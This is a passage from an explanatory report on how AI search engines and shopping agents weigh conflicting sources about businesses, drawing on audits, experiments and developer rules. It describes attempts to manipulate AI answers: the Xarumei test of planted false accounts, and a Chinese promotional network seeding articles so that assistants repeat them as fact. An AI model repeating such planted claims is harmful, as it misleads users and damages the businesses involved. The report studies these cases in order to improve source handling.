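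Models didn't always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was given the name, but only 53% when given the organisation's X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such weaknesses by adopting a name that resembles a trusted one. The models also responded differently to the year a source was established than to its equivalent age in years. Telling the models to disregard the source was largely ineffective.

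These were matters of judgement, such as which of two articles was better, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would accept a false closing time from a famous website.

### Agents that choose for the user

An agent may also have to pick a hotel or a product for somebody, which makes a preference for certain websites more harmful. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 models search the web for 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and research papers. Another model, which couldn't see where the results came from, judged which of the user's requirements each one met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites. They also put each result in every position in the list, so that its position couldn't explain the choice.

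Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, a similar booking site.

Agents even chose worse items because of the websites those items came from. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral.

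The name itself caused part of this. When the researchers swapped the source names shown on two items and changed nothing else, agents chose an item more often when it carried the favoured name. For shopping, the difference was 27 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 38.5 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Training can create such a preference without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request, and labelled each product with the name of an invented shop. One shop had the better product in 80% of the examples. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. No preference appeared when each shop had the better product in half of the training examples.

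Gaps in a listing also strengthened the preference. If a product's listing omitted the price, models tended to treat a favoured shop as cheap. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. A small business may therefore lose more than a well-known one when its page omits information.

Most of the comparisons were between shops or booking sites rather than between an entity and an outsider. One exception was the hotel chain Marriott's own website, for which the data showed no clear preference in either direction. The agents strongly avoided Reddit and Facebook when choosing accommodation. One hotel chain is weak evidence of how agents treat an entity's statements about itself, and choosing a hotel differs from deciding which of two check-in times is correct.

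The October 2026 study doesn't include the most capable models of that autumn. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Some mistakes do become rarer, though. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly avoided the error with collection dates, but that result doesn't show how they would weigh a bakery's website against a directory.

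### The paperweight company that didn't exist

The best-known test of an official website against false accounts comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei and used AI to make its website. He asked eight AI products 56 questions, many of which assumed something false, such as a celebrity endorsement or a batch of defective paperweights.

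In the second phase, he added a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to Xarumei's website. It denied several rumours, for example that another company had acquired Xarumei, and declined to give figures such as sales. At the same time he published three false accounts elsewhere:

- A blog post placed 23 "master artisans" in Nova City, California, which doesn't exist.
- A supposed insider on Reddit named the founder as Robert Martinez and described a workshop in Seattle.
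- An "investigation" on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, debunked some of the earlier claims. It then named the founder as Jennifer Lawson and placed the company in Portland.

All three contradicted each other and the FAQ. Makosiewicz asked the same 56 questions again and scored the answers himself.

| Product | With only the company's website | With the FAQ and the false accounts |
|---|---|---|
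| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | Right on 53 or 54 of 56 questions | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers; repeated false details in under 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often doubted that the brand existed | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories; repeated false details in nearly 40% of answers |
| Google AI Mode | Often doubted that the brand existed | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of questions, confusing Xarumei with Xiaomi | Presented false details as fact in nearly 40% of answers |
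| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Combined details from several false accounts |
| Microsoft Copilot | Coped with neutral questions but accepted false premises | Blended all three false accounts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answered that the brand didn't exist | Gave the same answer and never used the website |

The Medium article had the most influence. Gemini, Grok, AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all followed it over the FAQ. When asked about the workshop in Nova City, Gemini correctly replied that the place was fictional, but then said the company was in Portland, based on the article. Makosiewicz thinks the article gained trust by correcting obvious errors first. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that models judge a source by whether it sounds analytical, regardless of whether its numbers are valid.

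Makosiewicz concluded that AI search repeats the most detailed story even if it is false. Ahrefs has an interest in that conclusion because the article recommends Brand Radar, its tool for tracking how AI products describe a brand. Companies are more likely to buy the tool if they think a stranger's post can displace their own website.

### Did the official website deserve to win?

Roger Montti, who owns a search marketing business, rejected this conclusion in the Search Engine Journal article *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He argues that a real brand has reviews, links and years of mentions, and usually an entry in Google's Knowledge Graph. Xarumei had none of these. Nothing marked its website as official, so Montti considers all four sites equivalent and says the test involved neither truths nor lies.

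He is right that the website had little standing, since its only credential was a domain name that matched the brand. The experiment therefore doesn't show how engines treat a company with an established website. It is more relevant to new businesses, whose websites often have no outside confirmation either.

But even if the four sites were equally credible, most of the answers were still wrong. The false accounts put the workshop in three different cities, and an engine with no reason to prefer one account should have reported the disagreement. Gemini instead stated that the company was in Portland. The answers could also be checked against the truth, because Makosiewicz had made up the company and knew that no Jennifer Lawson had founded it.

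Montti has a stronger argument about the FAQ. In it, the company declined to disclose its location, staff numbers and output, while the false accounts supplied all three. The experiment therefore changed both who published a page and whether the page answered the question. Wan and colleagues had already found that models follow pages that closely match the question, whoever wrote them. A better test would put a city, a founder and a number of employees on the official page, then check whether models still chose the false versions. Even so, both ChatGPT models treated "we don't disclose that" as an answer, so models don't always prefer an invented figure to a refusal.

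He also counted 49 leading questions among the 56, such as one about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, so the error rates are a bad estimate of what ordinary users would see. The errors still matter, because people who have heard a rumour ask leading questions. After Google's false overview, customers at Anna Mae's asked the owner about a closure that nobody there had planned.

Montti's argument is least convincing on Perplexity. He credits it for confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi, because a user who types an unknown name has probably misspelled a known one. That would justify asking the user which company they meant. But Perplexity's answers kept describing Xarumei as a smartphone maker, which treats the two companies as one.

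The design is also weak because Makosiewicz published the FAQ and the false accounts together, so nobody can tell what effect the FAQ would have had alone. Montti's critique refutes the claim that AI products prefer lies to an official source, but the experiment still supports a narrower, useful finding. In late 2025, several products repeated detailed claims from unknown authors as fact, despite a denial on the company's apparent website.

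### A real promotional network

*GEOHunter*, published in November 2026, studies a real case of the same problem. It traces a Chinese network of accounts that publishes articles promoting its clients, in the hope that AI assistants will repeat them. Marketers call this generative engine optimization, or GEO.

One article described a client as the "king" in a supposedly traditional hierarchy of one king and four queens among bicycle brands. A page on another website, PCauto, repeated the hierarchy and shared a 2,630-character passage with the article. The Chinese assistant Wenxin gave the hierarchy as fact in two of three runs. In one it cited both pages, which would look to a reader like two sources, and in the other it cited only the PCauto copy. Gemini also repeated the claim. Google's AI Overviews did better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's title to commercial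 promotion.

The network had much less influence on the assistants where an official record existed than on claims without one, such as who is the king of bicycles. When the researchers asked whether certain clients were reliable, 9 of 50 answers cited an article from the network defending the client. But 19 of the 25 answers about a company that sells stock advice mentioned its regulatory penalty.

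### Which sites the engines cite

An audit like this one tests the search and the model together, so it shows what users get, but usually not why. If an answer cites a directory instead of a bakery's website, the model may have preferred the directory, or the search may never have returned the website. Forced-choice experiments can show that a source's name changed a choice, but they supply the documents and so leave out the search, which Chen and Koudas found to matter more than the properties of a page.

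*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) points out that an answer can mention a company without citing its website, or cite several pages for one claim. Citation counts therefore don't show which source determined the answer when sources disagreed.

Chen and Chen compared Google's results with those of a version of GPT-4o with web search. They used 1,000 questions that asked for rankings, such as the ten best laptops, and sorted the websites into three groups. Brand sites belong to companies that sell the product, social sites carry users' posts, and "earned" sites are independent media and review or comparison sites. The figures below are for Canada.

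| Sector | System | Brand | Earned | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Google | 36.6% | 40.6% | 22.8% |
| Cars | GPT-4o | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0% |
| Consumer electronics | Google | 22.8% | 54.1% | 23.1% |
| Consumer electronics | GPT-4o | 22.1% | 77.6% | 0.3% |
| Software | Google | 53.8% | 31.8% | 14.4% |
| Software | GPT-4o | 25.8% | 74.2% | 0% |

Chen and Chen describe an "overwhelming bias" towards earned media, such as reviews and news sites. In Canadian electronics, though, brand sites kept almost the same share, and earned media mostly replaced social media. The bias against brand sites was clearer in the United States, where earned media made up 92.1% of GPT-4o's citations on electronics.

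The word "bias" also suggests a mistake, and for these questions there may not be one. A manufacturer is a poor judge of whether its laptop is among the ten best, so it is reasonable for a model to cite reviewers if they are independent, though a comparison site may earn commission from the products it lists. The results don't show that GPT-4o would also favour reviewers for facts such as a laptop's weight or a shop's closing time. Chen and Chen work at the University of Toronto and have no obvious product to sell, but they wrote the paper partly as advice for marketers. They also used GPT-4o, the model they were testing, to sort the websites into the three groups.

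They also compared the websites that an AI engine and Google used for local businesses. The overlap was 20.6% for home cleaning, 2.5% for car repair and 0.1% for IT support, so a business that has corrected every page Google shows may still have errors on the pages an AI engine uses.

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Official company sites received 12.9% of citations, while news media, industry portals and social media together received about 69%. The company citations went to 6,589 websites, an average of about three citations per site.

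Answer engines seem to use a company's website more when the question is about that company than when it asks for the best in a field, which is sensible. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tracked answers to 1,562 questions about itself and its field. *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* reports that the agency's own website received over 35% of all citations, far more than any other source. This evidence comes from one company, which has an unusually large amount of material about itself online.

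AI products also differ in which sources they cite. Yext's *Four AIs, Four Different Answers* reports that between February and August 2026, Gemini gave the largest share of its citations to brand sites, while OpenAI's product gave the largest share to directories. Anthropic's product cited review sites far more than the others did. Yext sells software for managing business listings, so it benefits if businesses believe they must maintain many of them.

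Google's AI Overviews draw on social media more than Chen and Chen's results would suggest. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of 5,380 sources in one sample. The agents that Song and colleagues tested avoided both sites when choosing accommodation. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since one concerns answers to factual questions and the other a choice between hotels, but they are a reason not to assume that all AI products share the same preference.

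### How often the answers are right

The sample that The Decoder describes comes from an analysis the startup Oumi did for the *New York Times*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to Search Engine Land, Oumi tested 4,326 searches, and AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026.

Oumi also checked whether the cited passages supported the answers. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the company could check 1,609 of the newer overviews in full. Of these, 91% had the right answer, but only 39% had both the right answer and support for every claim. The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims.

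An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Oumi compared each claim with the exact passages that Google's links pointed to, but Google may have taken a claim from elsewhere on the page or from a source it didn't list. A single unsupported aside was also enough to fail an otherwise good overview. Oumi sells tools for building AI models and used its own unreleased detector to find the unsupported claims, so a high figure helps it promote its product. It checked the detector by hand on only a small sample. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

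On 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, correct answers rose from 89% to 94% after Google moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38% of the total, while correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder presents the last two figures as shares of the correct answers only, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%.

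*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an academic audit of 55,393 searches from March and April, found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims it examined. The gap between this and Oumi's 33% doesn't show that Google improved, because the two audits used different questions and checks. The academic audit also found that the websites cited in overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results beside them.

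Neither audit's findings apply well to a small business such as a village bakery. SimpleQA's questions each have one settled answer, but a bakery's closing time can change from one week to the next and may appear on only a few websites. Four other audits looked at companies, but people with something to sell ran at least three of them.

### Facts about companies

The research firm Empirank checked 1,257 factual claims that a search-enabled OpenAI model made about 182 local businesses it had recommended. Rijo (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, reports that the evidence confirmed 59.6% of the claims, contradicted 1.9%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted 38.1%. A few claims were too ambiguous to judge. The model made at least one wrong claim about 11.0% of the businesses.

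Checkers confirmed 99.5% of claims about a business's identity but only 19.2% of claims about accreditation. Most of the other accreditation claims went unconfirmed because the checkers found no evidence, not because the business lacked the qualification. An engine that repeats an accreditation claim without a record from the awarding body is relying on the business's word.

The audit also has a rare comparison between businesses' own statements and outside sources. When the model cited only the business's own material, the evidence confirmed 75.2% of claims, compared with 57.5% when it cited only third parties. This is weak support for the view that businesses are the better source for basic facts about themselves, because the first group had only 105 claims, the second had 1,064, and they covered different matters. If the checkers accepted a business's website as evidence, claims taken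 from that website would also have been easy to confirm. In addition, AI agents did the quality control, and the model's recommendations probably left out the most obscure businesses.

Searchable, which sells services related to AI search, reported worse results. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong*, the company put 13,365 questions about 165 London businesses to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. At least one basic fact was wrong or missing for 93% of the businesses. At least one was false, not just missing, for half of the smaller businesses and 32% of the larger ones.

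These figures sound alarming partly because Searchable asked roughly 81 questions about each business. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being false, 56% of businesses would get at least one false answer (1 − 0.99⁸¹). The difference between small and large businesses is more informative, and it matches Chen and Koudas's finding that models know very little about small brands. In a second test, on British high-street shops, one answer in 16 was wrong. Perplexity was wrong 10% of the time, Gemini 5% and ChatGPT 4%.

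Seer Interactive audited what six AI products said about it, collecting 28,123 responses in May and June 2026. When a product answered, it was right 95.9% of the time. Seer counted 31.2% of all responses as non-answers, with Claude highest at 46.3%. Not all of these were careful refusals. Seer counted four-fifths of the responses to comparative questions as non-answers, giving the example of a list of Philadelphia agencies that left Seer out. The most common error, made 223 times, was listing a former San Diego office as still open.

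Seer began the audit because answers from AI products included the claim that its account managers often left. It traced the claim to one client review from 2018, and complains that the products gave that review more weight than dozens of positive ones. One old review is too little evidence for a general claim about turnover. But Seer has an obvious interest in denying the claim, and the number of positive reviews doesn't show how many account managers left. An engine should attribute the complaint to one client in 2018 and look for evidence from former employees.

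The most useful audit for understanding how AI products choose between sources is Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. The agency asked seven products 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The products gave a number 91% of the time, and 64% of those numbers appeared on the brand's own customer service pages.

The title treats the other 36% as incorrect, which goes too far because large companies have many phone numbers. Seer concedes that several numbers for the hotel group IHG may all reach it. The overall figure of 64% also looks inconsistent with the breakdown by product. ChatGPT was the least accurate at 68%, and the overall figure can't be lower than that unless Seer calculated the two differently. Seer sells services to companies that want to improve such answers.

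The same audit found that when a product cited a page for a company's phone number, the number was on that page 93% of the time. So the products rarely made numbers up. They copied them from the pages they cited, 59% of which belonged to third parties such as GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers. A company decides its own phone number and has every reason to publish it correctly, so most of the remaining errors would come from choosing the wrong page.

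## Combining the considerations, and answering when sources still disagree

The products in Seer Interactive's audit sometimes copied from the wrong page. To avoid this, an engine has to check several things about each source in the right order, because an early mistake can make the later checks useless. If the reviews about the locked door are for a different Alder Lane Bakery, it doesn't matter how recent or honest they are.

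### The procedure

1. Fix the entity. Drop documents about namesakes, and establish who controls each page that looks official.
2. Classify the fact. The entity may decide it, know it best, have a motive to misstate it, or have no say in it.
3. Find the source with authority over the fact. If the search didn't return that source, search for it specifically.
4. Discount each claim for the interest of whoever made it.
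5. Merge copies, so that five directories with one supplier count once.
6. Adjust for age, according to how fast that kind of fact changes.
7. Weigh the cost of error, then choose between a plain answer, an attributed one, several answers and none.

The AI classifies the fact before looking for an authority because the same page can settle one fact and be nearly useless for another. It merges copies before adjusting for age because a copy is only as current as its original. Otherwise, a directory that imported an old feed this morning would count as new evidence.

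The third step often needs a second search. A query about Saturday hours won't return the company register, so an engine has to search the register separately to find out who owns the bakery. An engine can also stop early. If the baker posted a notice last week that she now closes at 3 p.m. on Saturdays, the directories are unlikely to change the answer.

The last step is to decide whether to give a plain answer or tell the user to check. Let p be the probability that the engine's best answer is right, L the loss if the user relies on it and it is wrong, and h the loss from checking. A plain answer has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Telling the user to check has a loss of h, assuming that the check settles the matter. The plain answer is better when p is greater than 1 − h/L. If a wasted trip to the bakery takes 30 minutes and a phone call takes three, the engine should give a plain answer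 only when p is above 0.90.

L should include losses to people other than the user. If customers wrongly believe that a shop has closed, each misses a small purchase, but the shop may lose weeks of sales, as The Viridian Bookshop apparently did.

### Default sources

The table gives a starting point for each kind of fact, and the evidence that should change it.

| Kind of fact | Default source | What should overturn it |
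|---|---|---|
| Hours | The channel the owner updated most recently | A dated notice of a change, or several recent visits that contradict it |
| Price | The checkout page or current price list | A compulsory fee added later, or a newer receipt |
| Policy | The business's page on that policy, or its contract terms | A later notice, or a law that gives customers more |
| History | The entity's own account, with attribution | A record from the time, such as a newspaper notice |
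| Ownership | The company register or another official filing | A later filing, or a sale that buyer and seller have both announced |
| Safety | The regulator, inspector or recall notice; for ingredients, the maker's current label | A newer inspection or recall, or an admission by the maker |
| Quality | Confirmed customers and independent tests, taken together | Signs of bought reviews, or a new owner or recipe |
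| Legal disputes | The court's decision or the filed documents | An appeal, a settlement or a later ruling |
| Closure | A dated announcement by the owner | Proof that it concerns a namesake, or later reports from customers who were served |

The default source for ownership, the company register, is less reliable than it looks because it holds what companies have filed, and Britain's Companies House had little power to question those filings until March 2024. An entry is conclusive about a company's registered name, but its information about who really controls the company is close to the company's own statement.

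The amount of evidence needed also differs from row to row. One credible recall notice is enough to overturn a maker's assurance that a kettle is safe, but one customer's complaint shouldn't overturn posted hours. Before an engine reports that a shop has closed, it should find a passage that names that shop at that address. A mismatch, such as the one in The Viridian Bookshop's street number, is a reason to check again.

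### Four questions about Alder Lane

A customer asks on a Saturday when Alder Lane Bakery closes today. The engine first looks for a notice about that day, such as a holiday closure, and finds none. Regular hours are a declared fact, so the baker has authority over them, but her website and her map listing disagree. Nobody involved gains from a false closing time, so the fourth step changes nothing.

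The next table combines the sources. Each row shows how well a source's evidence fits each closing time, and only the ratios within a row matter. The figures for the listing and the website already account for how old each one is. All the inputs are illustrative. The calculation assumes that the three times start out equally likely and that the rows are independent.

| Evidence | 3 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
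|---|---|---|---|
| Map listing, edited five months ago: 3 p.m. | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Website, undated: 4 p.m. | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Five directories, merged into one source: 5 p.m. | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Two reports of a locked door at 3:20 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after multiplying and rescaling | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The seven-year-old forum post is too weak to matter. Merging the five directories makes a large difference, because counting them separately would have given 5 p.m. a probability of 0.98.

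The result for 3 p.m. is just under 0.90, so the engine should give that time with a caveat. It might write: "Alder Lane Bakery probably closes at 3 p.m. today, according to the map listing that its owner edited five months ago. Its website lists 4 p.m., so you may want to phone first if you'll arrive after 3."

The founding date is an insider fact, and a mistake about it would do most users very little harm. The engine should answer that the bakery says it was founded in 1921 and that, according to the register, the present company dates from 2009. A tourist guide that repeats the baker's date adds no evidence if its writer took it from her website. A trade directory from the 1920s that lists a bakery at the address would support part of the claim, though it might not show that the same family ran it.

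The baker knows her recipes better than anyone, but she has a commercial reason to tell a customer with a nut allergy that the bread is safe, and she doesn't know how severe the allergy is. In Britain and the European Union, a food business must be able to tell customers which of 14 allergens, including peanuts and tree nuts, are ingredients in its food. Warnings about accidental traces are mostly voluntary, so a page without one is weak evidence that the bread contains no traces of nuts.

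The harm a wrong "yes" could do decides this case. If a reaction were only as bad as losing 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks, p would have to exceed 0.99997 before a plain "yes" made sense, and no web page can justify that much confidence. A plain "no" needs much less evidence, so if the bakery sells almond croissants from the same counter, or a customer reported finding a nut in a loaf, the engine should mention it even though the report may be old or mistaken. Otherwise it should pass on the bakery's allergen information with its date, decline to call the bread safe, and tell the customer to speak to the staff before eating any.

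Suppose the last customer asks whether the bread is good, and a search finds 30 reviews from the past year. The baker's opinion is weak evidence, and no authority can settle the question. The engine should set aside near-identical praise posted in the same week, and check whether the bakery has changed hands since the older reviews. It can then report, for instance, that most reviewers praise the sourdough and a few find the crust too hard. It shouldn't say that "85% of customers like the bread", because reviewers aren't a random sample of customers.

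### Simpler methods

A single fixed order of sources doesn't suit every kind of fact. If an engine always believed official registers first, then the entity, then newspapers, then everyone else, it would get the baker's closing time right, but it would also accept her word over her customers' about the quality of her bread. A fixed order does take less work to apply and is easier to audit. Anyone could predict the engine's answers, and a business would know which page to correct. Adding exceptions for each kind of fact would fix the errors, but it would also turn the fixed order into the table above.

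The usual remedy for unreliable pages is to restrict an AI to a list of approved sites. The best recent test of this is *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), from Iceland, where a university service answers the public's questions about the European Union. The researchers prepared 287 questions ahead of the August referendum on resuming membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

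| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judged that the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reasons reviewers could give for a flag | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |

The second row doesn't compare the two methods fairly, because reviewers could never flag a vetted article as untrustworthy. The rate for individual sources was also lower than the 35%, since reviewers flagged only about one in ten of the pages cited. Very few flags had a second reviewer's judgment to confirm them. But the first row does show the drawback of a closed collection. The vetted articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they didn't cover a question, the model usually declined to answer. When an answer did address the question, reviewers found the two methods about equally accurate, at 89% for the vetted articles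 and 85% for the web.

Reviewers also couldn't have identified the weak sources from the quality of the writing, because web answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others and addressed the question about as often. The most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the model had cited a secondary report when a primary source existed. An engine answering questions about a business would face the last complaint most often.

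The instructions for web search already included a list of trusted websites, which the model was free to ignore. When Einarsson and colleagues removed the list, the share of citations that went to those websites fell from 21% to 12%. A strict filter would raise the share to 100%, but it would exclude any page its compilers hadn't considered. Alder Lane's own website would almost certainly be missing, along with those of most small businesses. A list also gives whoever maintains it editorial power over what the public reads, which the researchers think is uncomfortable for a public body. They suggest letting users choose which websites the model may use for a question, though few people would do this to look up a closing time.

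The remaining option is to give a model all the pages and let it decide. A capable model can handle cases that no table covers, and models improve faster than anyone can rewrite rules. Yet the models in recent experiments often favoured repeated text and familiar names, and the results can depend on details that nobody thought important. For example, the Icelandic system never cited the national broadcaster RÚV in its 287 web answers. In the test of the trusted list, the same model answered the same questions and cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The main known differences between the system and the test were the required citation format and a gap of a few days.

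There is some evidence that models do better when they work in steps. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to assess each document, name the type of conflict and only then answer or refuse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and needless refusals, no untrained model scored above 0.429, and every trained one scored at least 0.826. With the shortest instructions, models trained only on finished answers did worse on every measure than those trained on the steps.

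Some of this gain may not carry over to other material, because the test's refusal questions came from the same published collection as some of the training examples. The steps also didn't cover whether a source had an interest in the claim or had copied it from another source. Still, the result supports having the model work through the procedure while ordinary software does the parts that need counting, such as merging feeds and calculating ages.

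### What labels add

A model can discount a self-interested claim only if it has information about who made it. Attaching provenance, the record of where a claim came from, to each passage can supply that information, but the measured benefit so far is small. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews an experiment with ASTUTE RAG, a system that labels which passages came from a search and which the model wrote from memory. Keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another and raised it by 0.6 overall.

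Those labels carried much less information than the procedure needs, omitting whether a passage came from the owner, a rival or a copied feed. Models may also make poor use of such labels, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. An engine would probably do better to pass on what a label implies. For example, "Five directories, one supplier, no date" is more useful to a model than five web addresses. Larger models likewise made better use of a stated end date than of a bare publication date.

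### What developers tell their models

The rules AI developers publish for their models' behaviour deal more with how confident an answer should sound than with which source to believe. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources", but this gives a model little help when a bakery's website and its map listing disagree. Google's manual for its human raters is more specific, because it distinguishes what a shop has for sale from how good the shop is.

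OpenAI's more useful advice is that a model should express doubt whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are, which has to be estimated before an engine can decide whether to risk an answer. Giving no answer about a closing time is only slightly better than giving a hedged wrong one, but a hedged wrong answer about a nut allergy could kill someone.

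In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Acme wants to acquire another firm. The recommended answer attributes the possible reasons to reports and adds that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states a motive as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation. The example implies that official confirmation would settle the question, which is only partly right. Confirmation from Acme would establish its stated reason, but Acme probably wouldn't announce that it wanted to remove a competitor, even if that were the real reason.

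The same rules help with the first step of the procedure. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the user means Rochester, New York, the larger city, then state that assumption and offer to switch. An engine could do the same for two bakeries with the same name, as long as a wrong guess would do little harm.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Model Spec, on August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions such as "Why is Anna Mae's closing?", which a model can answer fluently without checking whether the bakery is closing.

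Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for scepticism towards low-quality or unreliable websites, and it too leaves the judgment to the model. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* also advises users to review the sources Claude cites, because the quality of an answer depends on them.

### One answer, several or none

Disagreement between sources is a poor reason on its own to refuse to answer. Mishra and colleagues sort disagreements into five categories from earlier research, and the right response depends on the category. The examples and answers below apply those categories to Alder Lane.

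| Category | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two current sources give 3 p.m. | The time, stated plainly |
| Complementary information | A bakery from 1921, a company from 2009 | Both dates, with what each one marks |
| Outdated information | A forum post from seven years ago gives 6 p.m. | The current time, without the old one |
| Conflicting opinions | Reviewers disagree about the crust | The range of views, attributed |
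| Misinformation | A planted story claims that the bakery has closed | The correct fact, and a correction if the user has heard the story |

An AI should give one plain answer when the authoritative source is current and nothing credible contradicts it. Adding "according to the bakery" to an undisputed closing time suggests a doubt that doesn't exist, and readers will stop noticing such phrases if they see them everywhere.

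An AI should attribute a claim when its source has an interest in it or nobody has checked it. "The company says its jacket is waterproof" is accurate even if the jacket leaks. But attribution protects readers less than writers tend to assume because, as Hovland and Weiss suspected, people can remember a claim after forgetting where it came from. A reader may remember reading that a baker poisoned someone but forget that the source was an anonymous post. If a damaging claim has no better support than that, the AI should leave it out.

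An AI should show two answers when neither is probable enough to stand alone and the difference would change what the user does. A customer who plans to visit at 11 in the morning doesn't need to know that sources disagree about the afternoon. A customer who needs both times also needs to know where each comes from. Under the judging instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), an answer fails if it reports only that "some sources say yes, others say no", and passes if it names the source behind each position. A good answer about Alder Lane would add the dates, since they explain most of the disagreement.

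The engine should abstain when it can't tell which entity the user means, or when a mistake would be serious and no source has the authority to rule it out. It should still give what help it can, as in the question about nuts, where it passes on the bakery's allergen information and tells the customer whom to ask.

Most systems that researchers have tested answer too readily, including most of the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. *DuSE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 systems on tasks that combined a long conversation with documents. One, Joint-RAG, answered in 64% to 88% of the tasks where it should instead have asked for clarification, reported a conflict or abstained.

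Software can catch some of these failures after the model has written its answer. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) describes a system that marks some conflicts as unresolved and instructs the model not to pick a side without saying so. A separate program then rejects any answer that adopts one side without listing the conflict. This check can't show that a conflict is unresolved, but it works even if the model ignores its instructions.

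### Citations that didn't supply the answer

Attribution also assumes that the model used the source it names. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused*. They took questions that six small open models had answered with a date or another number, replaced that value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and a model that repeated its original answer had answered from memory.

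Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one model it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 17.6% when it was more than a century away. In the four larger models, claims from memory carried a citation about as often as other claims. Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of claim.

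The problem is probably smaller for a village bakery than for a famous company. One of the models gave answers from memory in 13.2% of cases where it could produce the value without documents, and in 2.9% of cases where it couldn't. Few models have learned Alder Lane's closing time, but many have learned the name of a large company's former chief executive and could attach it to a press release about the new one.

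An engine can guard against this by checking that the exact name, time or number in its answer appears in the passage it cites. The check would catch an answer that names the former chief executive if the press release doesn't mention that name. When the model's memory and the passage agree, the check can't show which one the model used. The answer may still be right, but the page hasn't independently confirmed it.

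### Correcting a wrong answer

A business that finds a wrong answer should first look for the page it came from. The citations are a good place to start, though they may not show the real source. Because engines retrieve different pages on different runs, the owner should ask the same question several times and in more than one product. Alder Lane's baker would find that her own channels disagree. She can correct both, add to each the date the hours take effect, and ask the directories' supplier to change its record. If she corrected only the directories, their next import could restore the old time.

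A false rumour is harder to correct, because the owner may have no page of her own to fix. CBC reported that the owner of Anna Mae's was doing everything she could to let people know it was still open. A dated notice on a bakery's website gives an engine text that contradicts the rumour, though several products ignored the denials on Xarumei's website. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google’s wrong AI Overview answer* describes how a software company changed an overview's answer about one of its features within days. Semrush sells tools for this kind of work, and one success doesn't show how often such efforts fail.

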